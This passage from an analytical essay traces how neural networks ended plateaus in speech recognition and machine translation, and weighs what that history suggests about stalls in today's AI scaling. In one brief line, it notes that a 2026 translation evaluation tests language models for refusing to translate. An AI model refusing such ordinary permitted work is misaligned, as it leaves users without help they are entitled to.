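| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 million | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 193 million | 27.8 | 30.1 | 30.3 |
| 386 million | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was useless when trained on 0.4 million words. It outperformed the plain phrase-based system once it had between 12 and 24 million words, but needed well over 100 million to match the phrase-based system with the large language model. A phrase table can include a phrase that appears only once in the training text, whereas a neural network starts from random numbers and must learn what every word means from the same text.

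The neural curve is much steeper, rising 8.7 points over the last five doublings against 5.1 and 2.5 for the others. A laboratory with a small collection in 2010 could therefore have tried a neural translator and correctly concluded that it worked badly on its data. But in the final doubling, the neural system gained only 0.8 points, the same as the plain phrase-based one. Neural translation reached higher scores, but its gains from more data were also shrinking.

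The amount of training text a neural system needed to beat a phrase-based one also depended on how the network was set up. Koehn and Knowles had used the same kind of network for every amount of text. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, adapted theirs to scarce data, with smaller vocabularies and stronger safeguards against memorizing the examples. With about 100,000 words of German–English text, it slightly outscored a phrase-based system. Koehn and Knowles's result therefore mostly measured how badly a network does on little text with settings meant for a large collection.

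Large language models have since changed how translation systems are trained, because they learn languages from ordinary text before they see many translations. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained Google's open Gemma 3 models further on text in 46 languages, then fine-tuned them on translated sentences. About 100,000 good sentence pairs were enough to fine-tune the largest models. Only 154 of those pairs linked Chinese with languages other than English, yet the models translated well between Chinese and those languages. The models still needed far more data overall, since the earlier stage had used billions of words, including translated text. Here too, each increase in data helped less than the one before.

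Koehn and Knowles's other main warning was that neural systems handled unfamiliar subjects poorly. They trained German–English systems on legal texts and tested them on medical ones, where the neural system scored 12.1 and the phrase-based one 18.2. The neural output was often fluent English that had little to do with the source. A phrase-based system in the same position leaves words untranslated, so a reader can see that something is wrong. In the first Arabic experiments, however, the neural system handled a change of subject better than the phrase-based one when translating from English.

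### The parity claim of 2018

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), at Microsoft, announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system was as good as professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the system and for human translations. Bilingual raters gave about 69 out of 100 to both the system and the translations that Microsoft had commissioned, but only about 62 to WMT's reference translations.

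Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), with professional translators as judges. When the translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they preferred the machine translation in 50% of cases and the human one in 41%. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the machine translation in 37% of cases and the human one in 52%. A sentence can look fine alone but give a person a different name from the one in the previous paragraph. The translators also found the human translations more fluent, both in single sentences and in whole articles.

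The test was also flawed because half of its "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler and easier to translate back into English. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) looked only at text originally written in Chinese and found that the human translations were clearly better than the machine's. They also found that expert translators saw a wider gap than non-experts.

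I would not call the Microsoft result empty.

The system matched commissioned translations when sentences were judged in isolation, which no phrase-based system had come close to doing. But the claim of parity with human translators depended on this lack of context and on a test set in which half the source sentences were themselves translations.

### Language models in the 2025 evaluation

WMT has since adopted both corrections. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used only texts written in the source language and supplied them as whole documents. They picked harder texts where they had enough to choose from. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100.

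General-purpose language models now dominate this competition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
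| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The evidence for some of these margins is weak. One annotator judged all the Czech–German translations, and another judged all the English–Czech ones. For English–Chinese, the correlation between annotators who scored the same texts was only 0.23. The human translators were professionals, but their work may not have had the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. So the table is evidence that the best systems rival ordinary professional work in several widely spoken languages, but not that they surpass the best translators.

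Automatic scores have become less trustworthy as developers train directly on them. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic measures in every language pair but one, then did considerably worse with human judges. Its developers had used two such measures as a training signal, much as earlier developers tuned phrase tables to BLEU. BLEU can now be misleading. In Shang and colleagues' tests of translation from English, GPT-5 scored 4.5 points below Google Translate on a version of BLEU, but the two tied on COMET, a neural measure that usually agrees better with human judgments.

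### What still fails

Speech was the hardest material to translate in 2025, probably because the systems mostly worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The top English–Estonian scores were 96.8 for fiction and 71.0 for speech. However, the fiction was not selected for difficulty, and scoring translations by marking their errors may miss what makes a literary translation dull.

Small languages and dialects fared much worse. Systems asked to translate into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, often wrote Swahili instead, and the best system scored 9.8. The human translation scored 9.6 and the annotators barely agreed, so the scores may reflect the references and the judging as much as the systems. Egyptian Arabic was a clearer failure. Several systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which ranked first on the automatic measures, got 3.2 from human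 judges.

Even in well-supported languages, accuracy remains a problem on everyday text. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the company's previous translation model made at least one accuracy error in 56.0% of 5,000 real-world samples, and left something out or added something in 21.2%. The new model cut mistranslations by 43% and omissions or additions by 74%, which would leave omissions or additions in about one sample in 18. Language models counted the errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. Koehn and Knowles had described the same kind of error in 2017, where the translation is fluent but departs from the source.

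Judging translations has become nearly as hard as producing them. In the same work, ten annotators each scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text, and experts then revised and averaged the scores to set a standard. On average, an annotator's scores and the standard favored the same one of two translations of a text only 54.7% of the time. Automatic judges also disagree. For translation between Mandarin and five languages spoken in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, one set of judging models gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 92, and another gave it 72.

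In response, the organizers of WMT26 (2026) planned to omit human references for many of the 23 translation directions and to encourage translators to start from machine output. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, about five and a half for each translation that an annotator checked. Annotators graded 49.1% of the errors as major. These figures cover weak systems as well as strong ones. According to Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the conference programme also has a test set for refusal to translate, a fault that phrase-based systems never had. For Northern Sámi, the programme includes a translator built from dictionaries and hand-written rules.

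## Was it a new method or an old one with more computing power?

One explanation for the end of the plateau is new ideas: training many layers, predicting context-dependent states directly, and attention. Another is that methods from the 1980s and 1990s succeeded once processors were fast enough and there was enough data. Most of the parts were old, but computing power alone doesn't explain the result, because shallow networks with as many weights as deep ones did much worse, and Gaussian mixtures gained little from much larger models.

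### How old were the parts?

Microsoft's researchers played down the novelty of their record-setting system. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, they wrote that the field had long known the basic structures of the system's convolutional and recurrent networks, though these networks had only recently become the best models for speech. The seven papers they cited for those structures date from 1987 to 1997.

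| Ingredient | Early version | Strong results |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2015 |
| Recurrent networks for speech | 1991 | 2014 |
| Hybrid of a network and an HMM | early 1990s | 2011 |
| Context-dependent outputs | 1992 | 2011 |
| Spreading a network's layers over several processors | 1993 | 2012 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2014 |
| Encoding a whole sentence, then writing its translation | 1997 | 2014 |
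| Pretraining one layer at a time | 2006 | 2009 |
| Training speech networks on graphics processors | 2010 | 2011 |
| Attention in translation | 2014 | 2015 |

Context-dependent outputs are hard to classify as old or new. Cohen, Franco and colleagues (1992), in *Multiple-State Context-Dependent Phonetic Modeling with MLP*, had already added context to a hybrid. By 1994 the same group was splitting the probability into factors, which kept the networks small. The networks of 2011 instead predicted thousands of states directly, and Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012), in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, call this critical to their accuracy. Direct prediction is the more obvious design, but networks with that many outputs took too long to train in the 1990s.

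Attention is the strongest candidate for a new idea that mattered. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiment, it raised BLEU by nine points with the same training text. Pretraining was also new, but speech researchers soon found that they could usually do without it.

### Neural translators in 1997

Forcada and Ñeco (1997), in *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, described a network that converted a source sentence into an internal state, then generated the translation from that state. The encoder and decoder of 2014 followed the same basic plan, but Forcada and Ñeco's network learned only simple translation tasks. Castano and Casacuberta (1997), in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*, trained a recurrent network to translate source text directly into target text. They wrote that earlier neural translators had required great human effort to prepare the training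 data.

*Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, 1997) compared a neural network with finite-state translators, which move between a limited number of states as they read each word. The sentences described circles, squares and triangles, using a vocabulary of about 30 words. On the harder of two Spanish–English tasks, after training on 3,000 sentence pairs, the network translated 98.4% of new sentences exactly, compared with 48.7% for the best finite-state translator. With 500 pairs, the network scored 53.1% and the best finite-state translator 1.1%.

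But the networks took days or even weeks to train, while the finite-state translators took minutes. The researchers used no more than 1,500 training pairs for one task because of the computing time. They listed smaller networks and more compact word representations as possible remedies.

Even the largest network was far from handling ordinary text. It had 80,360 weights and a separate input for every vocabulary word at each of 14 positions. With the 30,000-word vocabulary of Bahdanau and colleagues, the same design would need roughly 63 million weights, nearly 800 times as many. Going from 3,000 sentence pairs to the 11 million in the United Nations comparison would increase the work of each pass by a further factor of about 3,700. Skipping inputs that are zero and making far fewer passes would avoid most of that work, but training would probably still have taken years on the same machine.

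Faster computers would not have been enough, though. Even in 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues' network without attention translated far worse than Moses. The toy sentences used in 1997 were too short and regular to reveal the weakness that attention corrected.

### Counting the operations

For speech, it is possible to estimate how much more computing the new networks needed. Each weight takes about two arithmetic operations per frame to compute the output and four to compute the corrections, so

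$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{frames} \times \text{passes}$$

Chen, Eversole and colleagues report timings that imply seven or eight passes through the data for a network the size of the 2011 Switchboard network. The table assumes eight passes for every network. The number of frames and the training time for the 1998 network come from Ellis's slides. The voice-search row leaves out pretraining.

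| Network | Weights | Frames | Operations | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI, broadcast news, 1998 | 2.45 million | 32 million | $3.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 21 days |
| Microsoft, voice search, 2011 | 19 million | 8.6 million | $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ | – |
| Microsoft, Switchboard, 2011 | 45.1 million | 111 million | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 5.4 days |

The Switchboard network needed about 64 times as much arithmetic as the 1998 network. Training it at the speed of ICSI's hardware would have taken 3.7 years. Chen, Eversole and colleagues trained a network of that size in 5.4 days on one graphics processor (GPU), at roughly 500 billion operations a second.

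Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, which means doing the same calculation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, so it suits the same hardware. Veselý, Burget and Grézl had already adapted the training of speech networks to GPUs in *Parallel Training of Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2010).

The price of computing fell by roughly as much as the demand rose. *92¢ /MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (Aberdeen, Baxter and Edwards, 2019), a paper from 2000 that went online much later, describes a cluster of 196 ordinary PC processors that cost $150,913. The cluster trained a network to recognize printed Japanese characters and cost 92.4 cents for each million operations per second. Assuming a GPU and its share of a server cost $5,000 in 2012, the same speed then cost about one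 cent, so the price had fallen by a factor of about 95. At $10,000, the factor would be about 48. The Switchboard network was therefore about as affordable in 2012 as a network the size of ICSI's had been in 2000.

The cluster could have done the arithmetic for training the Switchboard network in about 18 days, but its processors could not have shared their results fast enough. With standard software, they took 8.5 seconds to combine their corrections for 1.73 million weights, so the Switchboard network's 45.1 million weights would have taken about 220 seconds. Deep speech networks need an update after every thousand frames or so, and at that rate the communication would have taken about six years. Aberdeen and colleagues wrote a faster routine and combined the full set of corrections only once per pass through the training data. In 2012, Chen, Eversole and colleagues knew of no published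 success in training deep speech networks with such rare updates.

A single GPU avoids the problem because all the weights stay on one card, but the problem returned with larger networks. The best network in Chen, Eversole and colleagues' comparison, with 156 million weights and 2,000 hours of speech, took 59 days to train. They made a smaller network train 3.3 times as fast on four GPUs by putting different layers on different cards. Microsoft's 2016 team spread the training over several servers and shrank each correction to a single bit, carrying the rounding error over to the next update. Training times on 2,000 hours of speech fell from months to between one and three weeks.

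### Was computing the missing ingredient?

The voice-search row suggests that the obstacle was partly a lack of knowledge. That network made 16% fewer errors than the best Gaussian system on its task, yet it needed only about twice as much arithmetic as the 1998 network. ICSI's hardware could have trained it in about six weeks, or longer with pretraining. But nobody in 1998 knew which design to try, and a laboratory could not have tested many at six weeks per attempt. Cheaper computing probably helped as much by allowing more experiments as by allowing larger networks.

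Seide and colleagues came close to a controlled test when they trained Switchboard networks with one layer and with seven on the same speech. The networks had about the same number of weights, so they should have needed about the same arithmetic per pass. The one-layer network made only 5% fewer errors than Gaussian mixtures, even with the computing power of 2011 and direct context-dependent outputs, so most of the deep network's advantage came from its extra layers.

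### Would Gaussian mixtures have caught up?

Gaussian systems had plenty of computing power available, since their training spreads easily over hundreds or thousands of servers, as Chen, Eversole and colleagues point out. Their models were also large. The 2,000-hour Gaussian recognizer in the same comparison had 18,004 states with 72 bell curves each, or about 1.3 million curves. If each curve has 39 centre values, 39 spreads and a weight, that makes about 102 million parameters, two-thirds as many as the largest network had. The researchers had also tuned the number of states and curves for accuracy, so adding more would probably not have helped.

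Both methods gained about equally from more speech. These are their error rates on the Fisher calls from RT-03:

| Acoustic model | 309 hours | 2,000 hours | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, discriminative training | 27.4% | 23.0% | 16% |
| Deep network with 32,000 outputs | 19.5% | 16.0% | 18% |

Discriminative training of the sound vectors lowered the Gaussian figure for 2,000 hours to 20.5%, and a wider network reached 15.6%, still 24% fewer errors. If the Gaussian system had kept improving with data at the rate in the table, it would have needed about 18 times as much speech, or 37,000 hours, to match the network. (None of these systems adapted to the speaker, which would have helped the Gaussian one more.)

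*Distributed Acoustic Modeling with Back-off N-grams* describes Gaussian models that Google built for voice search. They were about 100 times larger than usual, with 20 to 40 million bell curves, and were trained on 87,000 hours of speech. They made 11% fewer errors than Google's ordinary models with standard training, and 6% fewer than those with discriminative training. That is a poor improvement for a hundredfold increase in size, though *Large Scale Distributed Acoustic Modeling With Back-off N-grams* treats it as proof that big models trained on a lot of data are effective. Google's deep network for voice input removed 23% of errors with 5,870 hours of speech, although the tests may not be comparable.

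The experiment may understate what giant Gaussian models could do. Google trained them without discriminative methods, on transcripts from its own recognizer, and used them only to re-rank candidates from an ordinary system. Still, it is the most direct evidence available and gives little reason to think that more computing power would have closed the gap.

### A lower curve with a similar slope

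The new method has diminishing returns too. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks at Baidu on steadily larger shares of the same data, using about 50 years of GPU time in all. In translation, speech recognition, language modelling and image recognition, errors followed a power law over a wide range of data sizes:

$$\text{error} \approx \alpha D^{\beta}$$

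Here $D$ is the amount of training data, and the negative exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply errors fall.

| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Errors removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times as much |
| English speech recognition | −0.299 | 18.7% | 10 times as much |

The translation exponent is projected from the best network at each data size, with error measured as the share of words or word pieces predicted wrongly. The speech figure is based on character errors, without a language model, on up to 11,940 hours of speech, so it can't show that neural recognizers learn faster from data than Gaussian ones. On the telephone calls in the previous table, where the test is the same, the exponents work out to nearly the same value, −0.106 for the deep network and −0.094 for Gaussian mixtures.

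This fits Hestness and colleagues' finding that two quite different speech networks had the same power-law exponent, as did different designs of language model. A better design lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. Translation may be an exception when the comparison includes phrase-based systems, since Koehn and Knowles found that the neural system's quality curve rose faster over the range they tested. *OWLS* (2025) extends the power law to multilingual speech recognition, relating word error rate to model size and computing power.

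Larger collections of data also need larger networks. One of Baidu's speech networks, with 1.7 million weights, stopped improving at about 170 hours of speech, and another, with 6 million, stopped at about 860 hours. ICSI's 1998 network had 2.4 million weights and was trained on 142 hours, so it may have been close to a similar limit, though its design was very different. Computing power mattered so much partly because, when data and network grow together, the arithmetic for each pass through the data grows with the product of their sizes.

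### Is "a new method" the right description?

The field had to give up its older methods. Adding more Gaussians and more recorded speech was a very inefficient way to improve a Gaussian speech recognizer, and statistical translation systems gained less and less from more text. Speech recognition and machine translation needed better designs. Hestness and colleagues write that such improvements often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas adding data and computing brings smaller but predictable gains.

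The method was not new in 2011, and scale still mattered. To a laboratory that had kept working on hybrids since 1993, the Switchboard network was the old method with more layers, outputs and computing power.

Later gains also came from both method and computing power. In Microsoft's 2016 system, one pass through an hour of speech took a GPU 0.012 hours for an ordinary deep network, 0.022 for an LSTM and 0.60 for a convolutional network. In early versions of the system, the LSTM, a design from 1997, made 13% fewer errors than the ordinary network on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 and used less than twice the computing. The convolutional network made 3% fewer errors than the LSTM (7% fewer on CallHome) and used about 27 times as much computing.

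## What does the episode show about other plateaus in AI?

People cite this history as a reason to doubt that a plateau in AI will last. It shows that a field can slow down for years and then recover through a method that most of its researchers had set aside. But hardly anyone expected the recovery, and some of the conditions behind it may not recur.

### Did anyone foresee the break?

The best record of what speech researchers expected is a survey by Roger Moore. At a 1997 workshop, he gave attendees twelve statements about the future and asked them for the year each would come true, or an X for "never". One statement was that recognizers would be as accurate as the average human transcriber, and another was "No more need for speech research". Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, reports that 45% of the 180 attendees replied. Their answers were so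 pessimistic that those at the workshop agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies took notice.

Moore repeated the survey every six years, usually with extra statements. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the median dates for all five rounds. The percentages are the shares of people who answered "never", which counts as later than any date in the medians.

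| Survey | Replies | All twelve original statements | As accurate as the average transcriber | Most recognizers have abandoned HMMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 (17%) | 2020 (9%) | – |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 (22%) | 2030 (19%) | 2040 (41%) |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 (28%) | 2035 (19%) | 2033 (29%) |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 (17%) | 2030 (4%) | 2025 (9%) |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 (2%) | 2030 (0%) | 2025 (0%) |

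In the 12 years from 1997 to 2009, the median date given for the original statements moved 18 years later. One person in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. In 2009, people who had spent longer in the field were neither more nor less optimistic than newcomers.

The most pessimistic of the five survey rounds came in 2009, just before the plateau ended, when respondents expected human-level transcription in 2035. On Switchboard, recognizers matched professional transcribers in 2016 or soon after, depending on which estimate of human error is used. For telephone calls, then, the 1997 guess of 2020 was much closer than the 2009 guess. Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, counts two common benchmarks on which recognizers had surpassed professionals. But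 the survey statement covers all speech, and the few people who replied in 2021 still thought human-level transcription was nine years away.

Respondents to Moore's survey increasingly expected the old methods to be abandoned. From 2003 to 2009, the median predicted date for abandoning HMMs moved seven years earlier, and the date for abandoning n-gram language models moved from 2100 to 2045. Respondents also predicted a later date for human-level accuracy, so they can't have expected much from the replacements. The survey also didn't cover the component that was replaced first. The neural networks of 2011 replaced Gaussian mixtures but kept the HMM, and none of Moore's statements mentioned neural networks until 2015.

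That was also the first round in which the overall median date moved earlier. In an earlier paper from 2016 with the same main title, Moore and Marxer suggested that Apple's Siri and deep learning had raised confidence. By then IBM had already reduced the error rate on Switchboard to 8.0%, so the forecasts became more optimistic after the results had improved.

Individual forecasts were not much better. A senior Google engineer told a conference that "In speech, trends are incremental", according to Speech Technology's *Opening Keynote at Voice Search 2009 Looks to Future of Technology* (2009). Bourlard came closer in 1995, when he argued that the field needed methods that would do worse at first. But the research problems he listed ranged from signal analysis to decoding, and he did not single out deeper networks.

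Kenneth Church, a language researcher, predicted in 2011 that the next generation would rebel against statistical methods. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman (2021) write that the rebellion came but took an "unexpected turn" by reviving neural networks instead of returning to logic and grammar.

Deep learning's success in speech recognition did not settle whether it would work as well in translation. In a 2015 essay carried by Nautilus, Christopher Manning wrote that deep learning had so far brought language processing more modest gains than the sudden error cuts of 25 or 50 percent in other fields. He quoted the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who doubted that huge amounts of data and "black-box learning architectures" were the right approach to language. The following year, Edinburgh's neural translation systems won most of the WMT contests they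 entered.

### The argument from precedent

The usual argument is that any stall in today's AI need not last, because a different method restarted progress in speech recognition and machine translation after more data and money under the old method had brought little improvement.

The episode shows that a plateau in AI need not be permanent, even when more work on the existing methods has stopped helping. One good example is enough to support that claim, but it doesn't show how likely a recovery is, which anyone planning around AI would want to know.

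The claim that progress stalled is only partly true. In recognition of conversational English, the stall lasted seven years at most, and there is little evidence for it. In translation, progress slowed for only some language pairs. Recovery from a mild slowdown is weaker evidence about what would follow a complete halt than recovery from a complete halt would be.

Data and money brought poor returns, but for English telephone speech both had also stopped growing after 2004. The large government funding of those years went to Arabic and Chinese through the GALE program, and it did produce progress.

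Large language models, by contrast, have had rapidly growing training budgets. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, or one every six months. At that pace, even a method with steeply diminishing returns can look as if it is improving steadily. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* similarly argues that errors in OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws appear to fall smoothly as computing grows only because the charts use logarithmic axes. The exponents are small, so each further improvement takes far more computing than the last.

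A slowdown in today's AI could therefore begin simply because spending stopped growing. Carlini's example is the American space program, which stalled because the public stopped paying for it, not because rockets had reached a technical limit. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4% seven years later, then halved within another five years and never recovered. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had gone back when Carlini wrote.

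The evidence best supports the remaining premise, that a different method restarted progress. Making Gaussian models much larger had improved accuracy only a little, whereas deeper networks improved it a lot with the same recordings. But the new method needed far more computing power than laboratories had in the 1990s.

### Would the next recovery be as easy?

The hybrid recognizer already existed in 2004, having taken part in official tests in 1993, so the precedent is less reassuring for a field whose next method does not exist yet. Church and Liberman reply that the seeds of the next dominant approach can always be found in research communities that seem marginal at the time. But even a funder who knew in 2004 that the next approach already existed would have had to guess which it was. Other marginal communities were working on whole-phone models and on direct links between sound measurements,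 and neither approach replaced the standard one.

Computing also got cheaper without any effort from the speech laboratories. The Switchboard network of 2011 needed about 64 times as much arithmetic as the largest hybrid network of 1998, but the price of a calculation had fallen by a similar factor. AI companies now pay for much of the growth in the computing they use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in late 2024 that the leading companies were working at a scale of roughly a billion dollars (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). At constant prices, a method that needed 64 times as much computing would cost $64 billion, which a company might pay, but probably only for a method it already trusted.

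If progress in AI stalled now, today's computers would still be available, so researchers could test a new method at full scale almost at once, provided it needed no more computing than the old one. In 1998, a speech laboratory needed three weeks to train a network that was small by later standards.

Recognizers also had clear room to improve, because the best system of 2004 made about three times as many errors as a careful transcriber. Amodei used speech to illustrate a limit on improvement, since a person can hear what someone else says only so clearly. No new method would end a plateau close to such a limit. For tasks that no person can do, nobody knows where the limit is.

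### Two recoveries or one?

Speech recognition and machine translation were too closely connected to count as two separate cases. Translation researchers had borrowed their basic equation from speech recognition, and both slowdowns ended when the fields adopted the same general technique, recurrent networks trained on graphics processors.

A textbook formula shows how much this matters. If *k* of *n* past stalls ended in recovery and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one will recover at

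$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Two independent recoveries give an estimate of 3/4, and one gives 2/3. The difference is small because even two cases are very little evidence. Translation does add some evidence, since Jordan's doubts show that success there was not assured.

The formula is also valid only if nobody picked the cases for how they ended. That is a serious problem here, because people retell the story of speech recognition partly because it ended well. Fortner did pick it for the opposite reason in 2010, before the recovery, as an example of a dead end. But a fair estimate would need a list of fields that had stalled by 2010, including those that are still stalled.

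Progress towards accurate transcription and translation resumed after researchers changed methods, though the older methods, such as Gaussian mixtures and phrase tables, never recovered. Some goals take much longer. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky's prediction from the 1970s that a machine with an average person's general intelligence was three to eight years away. Anyone who expected the next method to produce such a machine within a decade would have been wrong several times.

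### Can anyone time the next break?

Scott Alexander tries to put dates on it in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay addressed to people who think that language models can't lead to human-level AI without a new paradigm. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *t* years has this chance of lasting at least *s* more:

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

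The chance is one half when *s* equals *t*, and three quarters when *s* is a third of *t*. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. That gives even odds of an equally important advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the odds are even within 16 years and one in four within about five.

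HMM speech recognizers dated from the 1970s, so they were about 30 years old in 2004. Applied then, the rule would have given even odds of a replacement by 2034, close to the medians in Moore's surveys, and only a 7/37 (19%) chance of one by 2011. Neural networks arrived in 2011, although they worked inside the HMM at first. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the HMM or the Gaussian mixture counts as the paradigm, and nobody in 2004 could have known which to choose.

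Alexander also argues that a wall would cause only "a few months of confusion" while laboratories tried out ideas they already had. Speech recognition took years, even though the eventual answer was already in the literature. One reason for delay, which Alexander's own account suggests, is that companies won't risk money on new paradigms while the current one still works. The alternatives would therefore start out underdeveloped, as hybrids were when they lacked speaker adaptation. But AI now has far more researchers and computing than speech recognition did, and AI systems have begun to help with the research. A few months may be too optimistic, but another delay need not last seven years.

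### Sutton's lesson and Amodei's

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, draws a different conclusion in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton cites a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s, in which statistical methods based on HMMs beat programs built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton calls deep learning "the most recent step in this consistent direction" because it relies even less on human knowledge and uses even more computation.

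Much of the record fits Sutton's lesson, which is to prefer learning and computation to hand-written rules. Neural translators worked without hand-built grammar, and deep networks learned most of what vocal-tract normalization had supplied. But the methods that stalled were also of the kind the lesson favors, since Gaussian mixtures and n-grams learned from data and Google could run them on enormous computers. A laboratory in 2005 could have used the lesson to choose these methods over rules, but not to decide that it should give up Gaussian mixtures.

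Amodei's confidence in scaling began with speech recognition. He recalls that when he joined Baidu in late 2014, everyone was saying that the field still lacked the algorithms it needed. He tried larger networks with more layers, trained them on more data, and found that they kept getting better. At first he thought this might be specific to speech recognition, but he later concluded from results with language models that the pattern was general.

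The same history supports two opposite responses to slowing progress. A researcher who remembers 2004 to 2011 looks for a new method, while one who arrived in 2014 makes the network bigger. Amodei allows for both. He recalls that earlier problems with numerical stability looked like levelling off until someone found "the right unblocker". He also concedes that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the expectation that scaling will continue. He has an obvious interest in that expectation because he heads a company that sells the results.

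### Has AI scaling hit a wall?

The best-known sceptic is Gary Marcus, whose essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in 2022. In Fortune (2025), he argued that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law, and might stop holding. His argument fits the statistical era, when the log-linear rule worked well for a few doublings of the translated text and then overestimated how well phrase-based systems would perform.

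The argument intensified in late 2024, when news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, describes how quickly opinion in the industry turned after these reports. "Now it seems like we are stuck," Marcus told Time. While accepting an award that December for the 2014 paper that introduced sequence-to-sequence translation, Ilya Sutskever said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because the internet holds only so much text (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024)). Pre-training here means learning to predict huge amounts of text, not the layer-by-layer method of 2009.

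The think tank Centre for Future Generations replied in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* that pre-training is only one part of building a model. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, pointed to recent rapid progress in another part. To make its r1 model, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an existing model hard problems, then trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. Carlini also saw signs of a plateau, since OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests. He thought that rapid progress and a five-year plateau were both possible.

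In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, from early 2025, Marcus called these events a vindication. He had a reasonable case for the narrow claim that adding data and computing to pre-training would not be enough, and Sutskever largely agreed with him. But it was wrong to call progress "stuck". Carlini listed proposed limits on language models and judged several of them already partly broken. One was that the models could not learn from little data, yet OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles from the ARC-AGI test after seeing fewer than four examples, though at great expense. In 2026, Alexander still saw language models improving with scale.

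This hardly counts as a second case of a new method ending a stall. Any slowdown in 2024 was too short to compare with the one in speech recognition, and the new training kept the same kind of network. Rewarding a language model for right answers is more like discriminative training, which improved Gaussian recognizers without replacing them, than like the switch to neural networks. Modern AI has not yet had a long plateau on which to test the precedent.
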